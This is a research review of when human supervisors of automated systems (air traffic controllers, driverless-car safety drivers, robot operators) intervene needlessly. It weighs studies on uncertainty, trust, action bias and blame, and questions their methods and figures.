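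In the 2015 experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues, people learned to time their commands to a swarm that was changing shape. They still almost always gave commands before the best moment, according to *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues. This is fairly direct evidence of premature intervention, because random timing errors would fall on both sides of the best moment. It may not be a bias, however, because a person who is unsure of the timing should aim early if a slightly late command does more harm than a slightly early one.

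### Uncertain predictions in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers know where the aircraft are, but wind, weight and engine settings make it hard to predict exactly where they will be in ten minutes. In several of the studies, controllers have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to break both limits at once, and the controller intervenes by giving one of them a new speed, altitude or heading.

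Greater uncertainty can lead to more needless instructions even when no human makes the decisions. Durand and Granger (2011) simulated conflict detection at several levels of uncertainty about where aircraft would be. More uncertainty produced more potential conflicts and more unnecessary manoeuvres. A controller who intervenes more when predictions are poor may be doing the same thing as the software, so the extra interventions alone do not show a bias.

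How much controllers intervene also depends on how far they trust the predictions. In *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007) presented 13 working controllers and seven trainees with pairs of aircraft converging at the same height. At their stated speeds, the aircraft would pass between 0 and 20 miles apart. Both groups always intervened when the predicted gap was under five miles. When it was wider, the working controllers intervened more often than the trainees.

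The paper explains the difference with a model in which a controller allows for each aircraft flying a little faster or slower than stated, and steps in if any combination of speeds would bring the pair within five miles. An allowance of about 2% reproduced the experts' choices, and one of 1% reproduced the trainees'. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 450 knots, will cross at right angles in 15 minutes and should pass eight miles apart. A 2% error puts each aircraft 2.25 miles ahead of or behind its predicted position. If one is ahead and the other behind, the gap can shrink to 4.8 miles, so the expert steps in. With a 1% allowance, the gap stays above six miles, so the trainee leaves the aircraft alone.

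Everyone in this experiment saw the same information, so it can't show what happens when information gets worse. The model's good fit isn't strong support for the model either, because the study was designed to calibrate it. A controller who allowed less for error but worried more about collisions might make the same choices. *A Theory and Model of Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, a later paper from the same research group, attributes controllers' safety margins partly to their expectations about uncertainty and partly to a preference for safety over accuracy.

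Loft and colleagues also describe a 1981 study by Bisseret in which only 30% of the pairs that experts acted on would have come too close, so 70% of the interventions were needless in hindsight. By the threshold formula, acting on all of them is still worthwhile if the benefit of preventing a breach of the limits is more than 2.3 times the harm of a needless instruction. That condition is easy to meet, because an instruction usually uses some fuel and a little time, while a breach can end in a collision.

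Bisseret's results include a rough comparison between better and worse information. Before judging a pair of aircraft safe, controllers wanted a sideways gap of about ten miles, twice the required minimum, or a vertical gap of 3,000 feet, three times the minimum. Climb and descent rates are harder to predict than progress along a level path, so controllers left more room, relative to the minimum, where their information was poorer.

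Some researchers have concluded that controllers act on pairs of aircraft they do not consider dangerous. In *Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko (2011) had 14 controllers rate the risk of conflict in a series of situations and how likely they were to intervene. The average rating was 7.30 for risk and 9.27 for intervention. The gap is less telling than it looks, because the researchers asked three questions about intervening (with a new height, a new route or both) and kept only the highest answer, which pushes the average up. A moderate risk can also justify a firm decision to act, so the two ratings need not match.

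The same controllers generally rated the risk higher as the vertical gap between two aircraft shrank, but only four of the 14 took that gap into account when deciding whether to intervene. Stankovic and colleagues suggest that busy controllers may intervene early because working out a vertical gap while an aircraft is descending takes a lot of attention, and an early instruction removes the need to keep watching the pair. If so, the needless instructions reduce controllers' workload, and an evaluator who leaves out the effort of watching will overstate how wasteful they are.

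More experienced controllers were not always more cautious. In the risk ratings, the more experienced half of the group gave lower scores and paid more attention to vertical separation than the other half. This seems at odds with the 2007 experiment, in which experts intervened more than trainees, although rating risk is different from deciding to intervene.

In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance* (2013), NASA researchers Mercer, Bienert and colleagues directly varied the quality of the information. Four retired controllers guided simulated arrivals towards Atlanta using software that predicted when each aircraft would reach a certain point. In the main runs, the researchers gave the software wind forecasts that were wrong by up to 30 knots, and made aircraft climb and descend differently from how it modelled them. The controllers delivered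 97% of 598 aircraft within 25 seconds of schedule. Neither punctuality nor distance flown changed significantly with the size of the errors.

In *Controller Strategies for Automation Tool Use*, Morey, Prevôt and colleagues counted the instructions that two of these controllers gave. The number seemed to rise with the size of the errors in one traffic scenario but not in the other, and there were too few runs for a statistical test. The differences between scenarios and between controllers were clearer. Both controllers gave about 50% more instructions in the scenario where aircraft had more time to lose before landing, and one gave about 30% more than the other throughout. Aircraft handled by the more active controller's team were slightly less punctual but flew somewhat shorter routes.

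The effect was small partly because the controllers could learn the errors. The researchers told them the source and level of error before each run, and a wind forecast that was wrong for one aircraft was wrong in the same direction for the next. One controller said he could work out the problem after watching two aircraft pass. People can't correct for random errors in this way, so these results are weak evidence of how noise affects intervention.

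Across all the simulation runs that Mercer and colleagues describe, aircraft came too close five times, each time when both the wind errors and the aircraft errors were large. Five cases are too few to test whether the errors contributed, and all of them came in the more demanding traffic scenarios. If the errors did contribute, these cases look more like late or missed interventions than needless ones.

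### Supervisors who hold back

In the 1976 report on the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens, supervisors also had poor information, yet they often let problems grow. Dekker and Woods summarise the report briefly and give no figures for how often supervisors waited or how often waiting was a mistake. But their account suggests that uncertainty does not always drive people to act.

The two groups were uncertain about different things. Participants in Coventry didn't know whether a car was stuck, but they knew that a call would hand it to an imaginary operator at no risk to anybody. The steelworkers didn't know how their actions would combine with the automatic corrections already under way, so stepping in could have made matters worse. People may intervene more when they are unsure of the machine's condition and less when they are unsure what intervening will do. The swarm experiment fits this pattern,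 because the delay hid the results of people's commands and they gave fewer of them. This explanation is still a guess, since none of these experiments varied both kinds of uncertainty.

Both kinds appear in Dekker and Woods's own study. They showed four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a picture of a future radar screen, under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers step in only when something went wrong. In the scenario, one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its height just after it had announced a climb. Its path would cross a stream of rush-hour arrivals.

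The controllers first tried to predict what the aircraft would do. They disagreed about where it would land, and nobody knew whether it was still at its last reported height. One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and would waste airspace. They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but expected the messages to overwhelm them. If they took control of only the nearest few aircraft, they could not tell what those behind would do, and might steer some aircraft towards each other. A general warning seemed pointless when they did not know where the danger was. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, given how much they didn't know, and another suggested that the pilots would have a better view on their own collision displays.

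Dekker and Woods call the choice of when to intervene a double bind. An early intervention has to be broad, because the controller does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect. It disrupts a lot of traffic on little evidence, and pilots may resist giving up control without an obvious reason. A late intervention can be limited to a few aircraft, but the controller has little time left and must take detailed control of them while the situation worsens. In terms of the threshold model, the probability of failure passes the threshold only after the best time to act.

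Operators may not learn from experience whether they intervene too early, because an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was needed. The paper describes a cycle in which a close call frightens controllers into acting earlier, then they may gradually go back to waiting. This account is based on conversations with practitioners, not on measurements.

The study explains well why people hesitate, but it can't show how often they would do so. The controllers discussed still images without a time limit, and the researchers did not run the same incident with better information. The bind also seems to depend more on the poor information than the paper suggests. If the controllers had known the silent aircraft's height and route, they could have moved the few aircraft in its way early and with good reason.

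### What better displays and messages do

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm telling the supervisor when to step in does not resolve the double bind, because it only moves the decision into the machine, where the trigger will typically be too early or too late. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off before there is a real problem, regardless of what the supervisor knows about the situation, while a high threshold means the supervisor takes over when the trouble is already serious.

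The amber border in Coventry was a simple alarm of this kind, triggered when a car had been stopped for only ten seconds. That is shorter than an average stop at a traffic light, and about 68% of all stops lasted long enough to trigger it. People can't use an alert that appears so often to tell which cars are stuck. In practice it reassured them, and they made fewer wanted calls as well as fewer needless ones.

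Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously reports how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the supervisor could look into any difficulty before taking control. They also recommend displays that show what could happen next. They didn't test either proposal in this study, but others have tested displays that predict what a system will do or show its goals.

In the swarm experiment, people using the predictive display found 18.9 targets despite the delay, compared with 16.7 without the display and 19.9 when there was no delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the handicap caused by the delay, because performance was not statistically significantly different from the condition without delay. With only 21 participants, that is weak evidence that the two were equal. The display hardly changed the number of direction commands, so any benefit came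 from choosing them better. In the later timing experiment, Nagavalli and colleagues found that people could perform better with displays that made it easy to see how far the robots had converged.

When a supervisor can't tell what a machine is trying to do, its own control commands may give it away. Suppose a controller moves a cursor towards a target at position *r*. The cursor is at *y*, and the controller sets its speed, *u*, in proportion to the remaining distance:

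u = K(r − y)

An observer who sees only the cursor has to guess the target from *y*, which lags behind. One who also knows *u* and *K* can work it out:

r = y + u/K

In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) found that this calculation reduced the typical error in locating the target by 30% in a computer simulation with a short reaction delay.

They then tested ten people, who watched a cursor and three moving targets and had to say which target a hidden operator was following. Participants were right 86.6% of the time when they had only the screen, 84.7% when they could also see the operator's joystick moving, and 88.3% when they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's. Only the difference between seeing and feeling the joystick was statistically significant. Some participants said they had ignored the sight of the joystick or found it distracting.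 The operator also made more errors in both joystick conditions, which complicates comparison with the screen alone. Extra information about a machine's intentions can evidently fail to help if it is presented awkwardly. The experiment measured understanding, not intervention, so it is unclear whether participants who felt the commands would have intervened at better times.

Plain text messages have been the best predictor of when people intervene. In the Coventry study, they influenced interventions more than the border or the length of the stop did, and most participants said they relied on them. But the messages did not change, so during a long passenger stop participants were given a reason at the start and learned nothing more about how the stop was progressing.

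Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirmation when all is going as expected and nothing when it is uncertain, so that silence prompts the supervisor to step in. Their results suggest that people would do so. But a supervisor cannot tell an uncertain car from one with a broken connection, because both are silent. The confirmations also have to be correct. They discourage interventions of every kind, so a stuck car that kept reporting a normal stop could wait a long time for help.

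## How often do interventions prove needless or harmful?

Many interventions bring no benefit and a few do harm, though skilled supervisors usually get better results than the machine would alone. Nobody has established a general rate. Estimates of the share that bring no benefit range from about 30% to more than 99%, largely because researchers define "intervention" and "better outcome" differently. All these figures also depend on estimating what the machine would have done alone.

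### Estimating what would have happened

The simplest method is to run the machine once with a supervisor and once without. This suits robots on a closed course, but no two runs are identical, and the result is only an average.

Simulation allows a finer comparison, because researchers can return to the moment when the supervisor stepped in and let the machine carry on alone. This is easiest with software. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to score supervisors of software agents in a simulated office. The supervisor can replace one action during a run, just before the agent does something irreversible, and is penalized for disrupting a run that would have succeeded or for letting a mistake through. The supervisors are AI models, but the same scoring would work for people. With cars and robots, a simulator has to stand in for the physical world, so the result depends on how accurate the simulator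 is.

An independent judge can also assess takeovers. In a field test of a self-driving vehicle for *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rater who did not know which of two controllers was in use attributed four of seven takeovers to errors in the vehicle's plan, one to an out-of-date command and two to external causes. Such ratings help explain why a driver took over, but they don't show whether the takeover was necessary, since the vehicle may replace a bad plan a second later.

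Whatever the method, researchers need to know who was in control at each moment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, describes a robot that misses a mug, gets help from a remote operator and then finishes the task alone. Anyone who saw only the last part would credit the robot with a success. The survey recommends recording both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out, which would also help researchers start to work out what the help achieved.

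### Safety drivers who take the wheel

Companies that test driverless cars were early users of re-simulation. California requires them to report each year how often their test drivers took control because of a software failure or for safety reasons. Fortune (2016) reported that after such a takeover, Google replayed the situation in its simulator to find out what the car would have done. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, Google's 2015 report covered 69 takeovers, and Google calculated that the car would probably not have hit anything in 56 of them.

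By that measure, 81% of the takeovers were needless, though they were probably still sensible. Under the threshold formula, taking over all 69 times was worthwhile if the benefit of avoiding a contact was more than 4.3 times the harm of a needless takeover, and a few seconds of manual driving do very little harm. Google also said it had found behaviour that could cause contacts in other settings, so some of these takeovers helped engineers fix faults. Outsiders could not check the calculations, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, asked Google to release its video and technical data from the incidents.

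The project later became Waymo, which published a fuller account of the method. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each takeover, the simulator started with the car's position, speed, acceleration and recorded sensor data, then ran the version of the software that the car had been using at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, the researchers replaced that path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.

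They explain the need for this last step with the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The operator takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation, the software slows the car much more, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it. But that vehicle's movements come from the recording, in which its driver had no reason to brake. A real driver would probably have slowed down too, so the collision may disappear once the model replaces the recording.

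Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, 29 in all, led to a simulated contact, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues counted every event that ended automated driving, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so the other 99.9% were not necessarily mistakes by operators. California's definition, which Google used in 2015, is narrower. This difference, along with four years of work on the software, could explain why the share of takeovers that prevented a contact fell from 19% to under 0.1%.

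Whether an intervention prevented contact is also a narrow test of whether it helped. The operator who drove on past the pedestrian avoided a pointless delay, but by that test the takeover prevented nothing.

The simulations may also miss some contacts. The researchers modelled other people's reactions only where paths overlapped, so this step could remove a contact but not add one. If a cyclist changed course because the operator braked, the cyclist's recorded path might stay clear of the simulated car, even though the cyclist might have hit a car that kept going. The model also gave only one response to each situation, whereas an inattentive driver might brake too late. Waymo calls the simulations informative but not definitive.

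If the simulations are roughly right, the few takeovers that mattered were valuable, because they prevented 29 contacts, more than the 18 that actually occurred. At least one of those 18 happened during 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Five of the 29 simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag, compared with three of the 18 actual ones. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

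### Early interventions in simulated tunnels

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Unlike a safety driver, who can see the road from inside the car, the participants had only a map, camera pictures and status messages. The researchers made the robot fail at one point in each mission, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much more ground the robot covered.

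The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience or the five experts, who tended to wait until the robot was close to the planned failure. When novices intervened, the area covered did not differ significantly from that covered by the robot alone (*p* = .13), and some of their interventions reduced coverage. Both more experienced groups did significantly better than the robot alone, and experts had the highest coverage in three of the four missions.

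The non-significant result for novices does not show that their interventions made no difference. The statistics imply that the researchers had only one unsupervised run for each tunnel system, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The analysis also appears to treat each participant's four missions as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups seem more certain than they are. This matters most for the experts, because there were only five of them.

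Besides acting too early, people sometimes executed interventions badly. Experts usually pointed the robot away from the place where it was failing, while less experienced people often set it facing the wrong way and caused detours. In one mission, novices and people with moderate experience directed it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty. Telling people to wait longer would not necessarily have improved these interventions. People's confidence did not indicate who needed more practice. Among the 19 who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experts at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2.

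In the third mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. The others replaced an efficient run with a worse one, which is the study's clearest sign of harmful intervention.

The experiment's rules probably exaggerated that harm. Participants who used their only waypoint early could do nothing when the robot made its real mistake later, whereas most supervisors can step in again. All 27 participants also seem to have intervened in all four missions, so the experiment measured when people step in rather than whether they do. A participant who knows that a waypoint is available and that the robot may run into difficulties has little reason not to use it.

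After the missions, all participants said they would help a robot that asked, except two who had no preference. Most also wanted the robot to be the one to ask. Jiang and colleagues report that this preference was especially strong among novices, but the effect of experience was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether requests for help would have improved participants' timing. Such requests would work only if the robot could recognise its own failures, and in the third mission it would have had to recognise that it was choosing the wrong tunnel.

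### Search missions with and without an operator

Human supervision looks better in tests with real robots on a real course. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots that search underground spaces. Four were earlier cave runs, all with an operator, which the researchers analysed from the logs. The comparison with full autonomy is based on the other 12, which took place at a test site in Brisbane.

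Two expert operators, each with about 100 previous runs, supervised three or four tracked and legged robots for 30 minutes. The robots had to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Each mission with an operator in charge was paired with another on the same course in which the operator could not direct the robots and only confirmed what the robots found. Safety staff could still stop a robot that was about to cause damage.

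| Objects found, out of 16 | With operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report a total of 81 for the robots alone, which matches their results for each mission only if it includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out. Either way, the operators' advantage comes mostly from one pair of missions. On the second course, robots without an operator failed to explore beyond a narrow gap and found seven objects. In the matching run, the operator got them past the gap and the team found 14. Without that pair, the totals are 76 out of 80 with an operator and 72 without one.

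Help was therefore very valuable when the robots got stuck, but made little difference on average otherwise. The operators' teams also covered about 11% more ground. They had two safety incidents, compared with three for the robots alone, but these are too few to establish a difference.

The operator may sometimes have slowed the search. In the last pair of runs, the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner alone than with an operator. One operator said, "I think the robots actually covered the course quicker than I did". In another pair, however, the team with an operator found its 15th object more than 11 minutes sooner than the robots alone, so the result of one pair is a poor guide to the next.

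Steering also took attention away from other work. Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a report of a possible object when they could direct the robots, and 68 seconds when they could not. They then took another 101 seconds to submit it when they could direct the robots, compared with 31 when they could not. Steering can't explain the whole gap, because the unsupervised run always came second, when the operator had already seen the same objects on the same course. Operators in that run also had less to do because they couldn't correct a wrong label or position.

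Most of the interventions were mild. Operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission, and 70% of the time the robots found their own way while following priorities the operator had set. Because the experiment compared whole missions, it doesn't show how many of these instructions were needless, although one operator said a couple of the hints were perhaps unnecessary. In an earlier cave run outside the experiment, the operators distrusted the robots and took manual control, and the robots rolled over and damaged their hardware.

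The design also gave operators a rare chance to see what happens if they do nothing. Both said that watching the robots had raised their opinion of them, and one concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason". Robinson and colleagues suggest that watching without intervening could be useful training for new operators. But the experiment did not measure whether the two intervened less afterwards, and one of them thought that intervening might have saved a robot from a fall.

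### Repeated corrections

The tunnel experiment allowed only one intervention, but many supervisors correct a machine repeatedly. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. The participants already knew how to operate robots remotely. They could take control whenever the arm seemed to be failing or making too little progress. They were in control for about a fifth of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

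To judge these corrections, the researchers trained a separate program on each task until it performed well, then used it to estimate how many steps remained from any position. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but people tended to take over after the arm had stopped getting closer to its goal or had moved further from it. When a model based on stalled progress predicted a takeover, it was correct only 17.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, so most of the variation in timing remains unexplained.

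Depending on the participant, 30.1% to 48.2% of corrections were no better than the robot's own action. The average correction left about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action would have, compared with 1.9 times when people demonstrated the task. People may have taken over in harder situations, which could explain some of the difference.

This comparison probably undervalues the corrections. The estimate assumes that perfect control follows each action, whether a person or the robot chose it. But a stalled robot may take one reasonable step and then get stuck again, while the person continues towards the goal. A fairer test would let the robot continue under its own flawed control and compare its results with the person's several seconds later.

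The researchers also scored whole stretches of human control, and in 30.1% of them the arm ended up further from its goal. This figure doesn't measure the rate of needless intervention either, because the arm might have ended up even further away on its own. The estimates also favour the program's own way of doing a task. If it learned to grip an object from the left, a person who moves the arm round to the right may appear to be moving it away from the goal, even though both grips work. And because the robot was still learning, a correction that made no progress at the time could have improved its later attempts.

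Frequent corrections can also harm performance when each one is a new plan rather than a movement. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied people supervising a simulated network of unmanned vehicles. Algorithms divided the tasks among the vehicles and prompted operators, at three different rates, to consider new plans. Rapid replanning could raise workload enough to worsen the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and reduced what the network could achieve.

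This link between frequent replanning and worse results is a more direct sign of excessive intervention than a high count of replans alone. It does not prove that frequent replanning caused them, because the operators chose when to replan, and some may have done so more often because their missions were already going badly. People with negative views of unmanned aircraft also tended to perform poorly, while those who played video games tended to cooperate more with the automation and get better results.

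### Frequency and harm

A count of interventions is the easiest measure to collect. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists intervention frequency among the established measures of human performance and defines it as how often an operator interacts with the machine. This measure doesn't separate needed interventions from needless ones, and it depends on the machine as much as on the person. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into a backpack, a supervisor took over 36 times during training with one learning method and 17 times with another. The robot trained with the second method completed the task in half its trials, while the one trained with the first never did. The supervisor probably took over less often with the second method because the robot learned faster, rather than because the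 supervisor was more patient.

A falling count can be bad news as well. *Physical AI* cautions that fewer interventions are not necessarily an improvement if failures increase.

The share of interventions that are needless is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Suppose one supervisor steps in 1,000 times. In 990 cases this achieves nothing and wastes one unit of effort, and in the other ten it prevents a loss of 200 units. Although 99% of the interventions are needless, they save 1,010 units overall. A second supervisor steps in only 20 times, gaining ten units on 15 occasions and breaking equipment worth 100 units on the other five. Only a quarter of these interventions are needless, but overall they lose 350 units. Waymo's safety drivers probably resemble the first supervisor, since their takeovers were frequent and each wasted little. The operators who rolled their robots over in the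 cave made the same kind of mistake as the second.

Bogg and Birrell varied the quality of the supervisor's information by withholding an alert. None of these studies did, so they can't show that poor information made needless interventions more common. Their samples are also unusual: two expert operators, five experts in a simulator, eight people helping a robot to learn, and trained drivers whose job was to be cautious. A control-room worker at the end of a night shift might intervene much more or much less often than these people did.

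Samples of interventions also leave out the times when a supervisor should have stepped in and did not. Waymo's list of 18 actual contacts offers limited evidence of these. In 14 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, usually while it was stopped, and an operator could have done little about that. A better operator might have prevented one or two of the other four. To find out whether the operators stepped in too readily or not readily enough, researchers would also have to examine near-collisions in which the operator did not intervene.

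## Why do people step in when waiting would be better?

Supervisors who step in too early may prefer doing something to doing nothing, distrust the machine, fear blame for standing by, or not know that the machine can recover without help. Experiments with people running simulated plants best support the explanation that supervisors distrust the machine and are overconfident in themselves. The best-known evidence for a preference for action comes from football, and it is weaker than it first appears. Fear of blame can lead supervisors to hold back as well as to step in.

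### Goalkeepers who jump

If people have an action bias, they will act too often even when they trust the machine and know how well it copes. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, looked for this bias in penalty kicks. The ball reaches the goal in only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so a goalkeeper has to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre before seeing clearly where it is going. The researchers collected 311 kicks from top leagues and championships, and three judges recorded where each ball went and what the keeper did. The researchers excluded 18 kicks that missed the goal or hit its frame and seven on which the judges disagreed.

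In the remaining 286 kicks, keepers jumped 268 times and saved 36 shots (13%). They stayed in the centre 18 times and saved six (33%). Staying put looked more than twice as effective, yet keepers did it for only 6% of kicks.

Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people feel worse about a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one, and they find it easier to imagine undoing something unusual than something normal. Doing nothing is usually normal, so people tend to regret actions more than inaction. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people thought an investor who missed out on $1,200 by switching shares would feel more regret than one who missed out on the same amount by not switching. For goalkeepers, jumping is normal, so they should feel worse about a goal if they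 stood still.

The researchers also surveyed 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, and 25 of them considered jumping more normal than staying. The evidence that keepers would regret staying more is weaker. Seventeen said they would feel equally bad about a goal whether they had jumped or stayed. Among the rest, 11 would feel worse after staying and four after jumping, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .07).

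The finding that staying works better depends on 18 kicks. If one of the six saved shots had gone in, the same test would have given a *p* value of about .09 instead of .02. Ten of the 18 kicks (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks in the sample. The keepers may have been lucky, or they may have stayed because something in the kicker's run-up showed where the shot would go. They saved 60% of the central shots and none of the others. At that rate, staying for all 286 kicks would have saved about 17%, only slightly better than jumping.

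Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that if goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would aim for the sides and staying would no longer work. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) analyses penalties as a game in which each player responds to the other's strategy, and adds data on 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga. It finds that keepers' choices are very close to optimal and concludes that jumping is a useful rule of thumb.

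This objection matters less for supervisors, because a stationary car does not change its behaviour to exploit a monitor who waits. But a goalkeeper facing a penalty can't wait for better information. Needless intervention can also take up an operator's time or interrupt a machine that was coping, which a needless jump does not. Even if goalkeepers have an action bias, we would not know how large it is among supervisors.

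A sensible preference for acting can easily look like a bias. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone that handed over control in ten emergencies. Participants deliberately rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. To test for action bias, an experiment has to include situations in which doing nothing works.

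Researchers could test norm theory on supervisors. It predicts that safety drivers told to take over whenever they are in doubt will regret a missed intervention more than a needless one, while pilots who normally leave the autopilot on will feel the reverse. What counts as normal can also change. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite experiments by Zeelenberg and others in which people thought it more normal for a coach to change the team after a heavy defeat than to keep the same players. A similar shift might help explain why, as Dekker and Woods describe, air traffic controllers act earlier after a close call.

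### Trust and self-confidence

Supervisors with no preference for acting may still take over because they think they can do better than the machine. Researchers tested this idea in the 1990s with simulated milk pasteurisation plants, where people could leave equipment on automatic or control it by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, proposed that the choice depends on how much people trust the automatic controllers and how confident they are in their own manual control. When their self-confidence exceeds their trust, they tend to take over.

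Distrust and overconfidence both affect the intervention threshold. Distrust raises the supervisor's estimate of *p*, the probability that the machine will fail. Overconfidence raises their estimate of *B*, the benefit of stepping in. A monitor who overestimates how many stuck cars the operators can free will therefore set the threshold too low and call for help too often.

Muir and Moray (1996) found a strong correlation between people's trust in automation and their use of it. People used controllers they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted the controller. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. These results support the theory, but they do not by themselves show a bias, because taking over from a bad controller is the right decision. Needless intervention should result only when people trust a controller less than its performance warrants.

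FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate these findings, from 2021, and records it as a failure. Participants in the replication used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in the original study. The results also differed on how trust develops. The general link between trust and intervention remains plausible, but these differences are a reason not to assume that the exact patterns from one simulated plant apply to other machines.

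Some evidence suggests that people are slower to give up manual control than to take it. In Lee and Moray's *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992), people switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances impaired manual control instead, very few switched to automatic, and some stayed in manual until the plant failed catastrophically. An intervention that began for a good reason can therefore do harm by going on too long.

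Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared people's reliance on a machine with the ideal. They measured how much of the uncertainty about a person's choice, *X*, remains once we know the machine's output, *Y*:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A person who always follows the machine scores 0, and one whose choices are unrelated to its output scores 1. If the machine recommends each of two options half the time, and the person overrules it in a randomly chosen tenth of cases, the score is 0.47. The score does not depend on whether overruling the machine was wise, so Douer and Meyer compared it with the score of someone who used the machine optimally.

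In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. Their scores differed systematically from the ideal only when people who were poor at the task had a much better system and relied on it too little. This is good evidence that people overrule better machines, although the participants were judging individual items, not watching a machine that could recover over time.

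Seeing a machine make errors may deepen people's distrust of it. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites three other papers that report the same effect. These studies mostly concern advice and forecasts. If the effect carries over to supervision, needless interventions should become more common after a visible failure, even when the failure is weak evidence of how the machine will perform next.

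Frequent false alarms can also make people reluctant to use automation, as Parasuraman and Riley argued in a 1997 review. But how false alarms affect intervention depends on what people stop trusting. People who stop believing a failure alarm will miss real failures, but if they conclude that the whole machine is unreliable, they may take over when it is working well.

### Blame for acting and for standing by

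*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that, when the right choice was clear, people judged a supervisor more harshly for acting wrongly than for doing nothing. Fear of blame would encourage needless intervention if people did the reverse. In the study, Americans judged fictional crashes in which a self-driving car under human supervision killed a pedestrian. In one story, the supervisor steered the car off a safe course and into the pedestrian. In the other, the car was heading for the pedestrian and the supervisor failed to steer away. The ratings below combine blame and causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and those for the car include its maker.

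| | Supervisor, wrong intervention | Supervisor, missed intervention | Car, wrong intervention | Car, missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 86.9 | 72.7 | 16.2 | 57.2 |
| Second study | 83.1 | 70.2 | 22.1 | 59.5 |
| Third study | 38.0 | 41.6 | 28.1 | 36.7 |

In the first two studies, the supervisor received about 13 or 14 points less blame for a missed intervention than for a mistaken one. Part of this gap may be due to the car sharing the blame for the missed intervention, since it had also made a mistake. But most of the gap remained when the second study tested an ordinary car with no automated driver. Its human driver received a blame score of 84.5 for swerving into a pedestrian and 75.7 for failing to swerve away. The gap disappeared in the third study, where every choice killed somebody and the wrong one killed five people instead of one.

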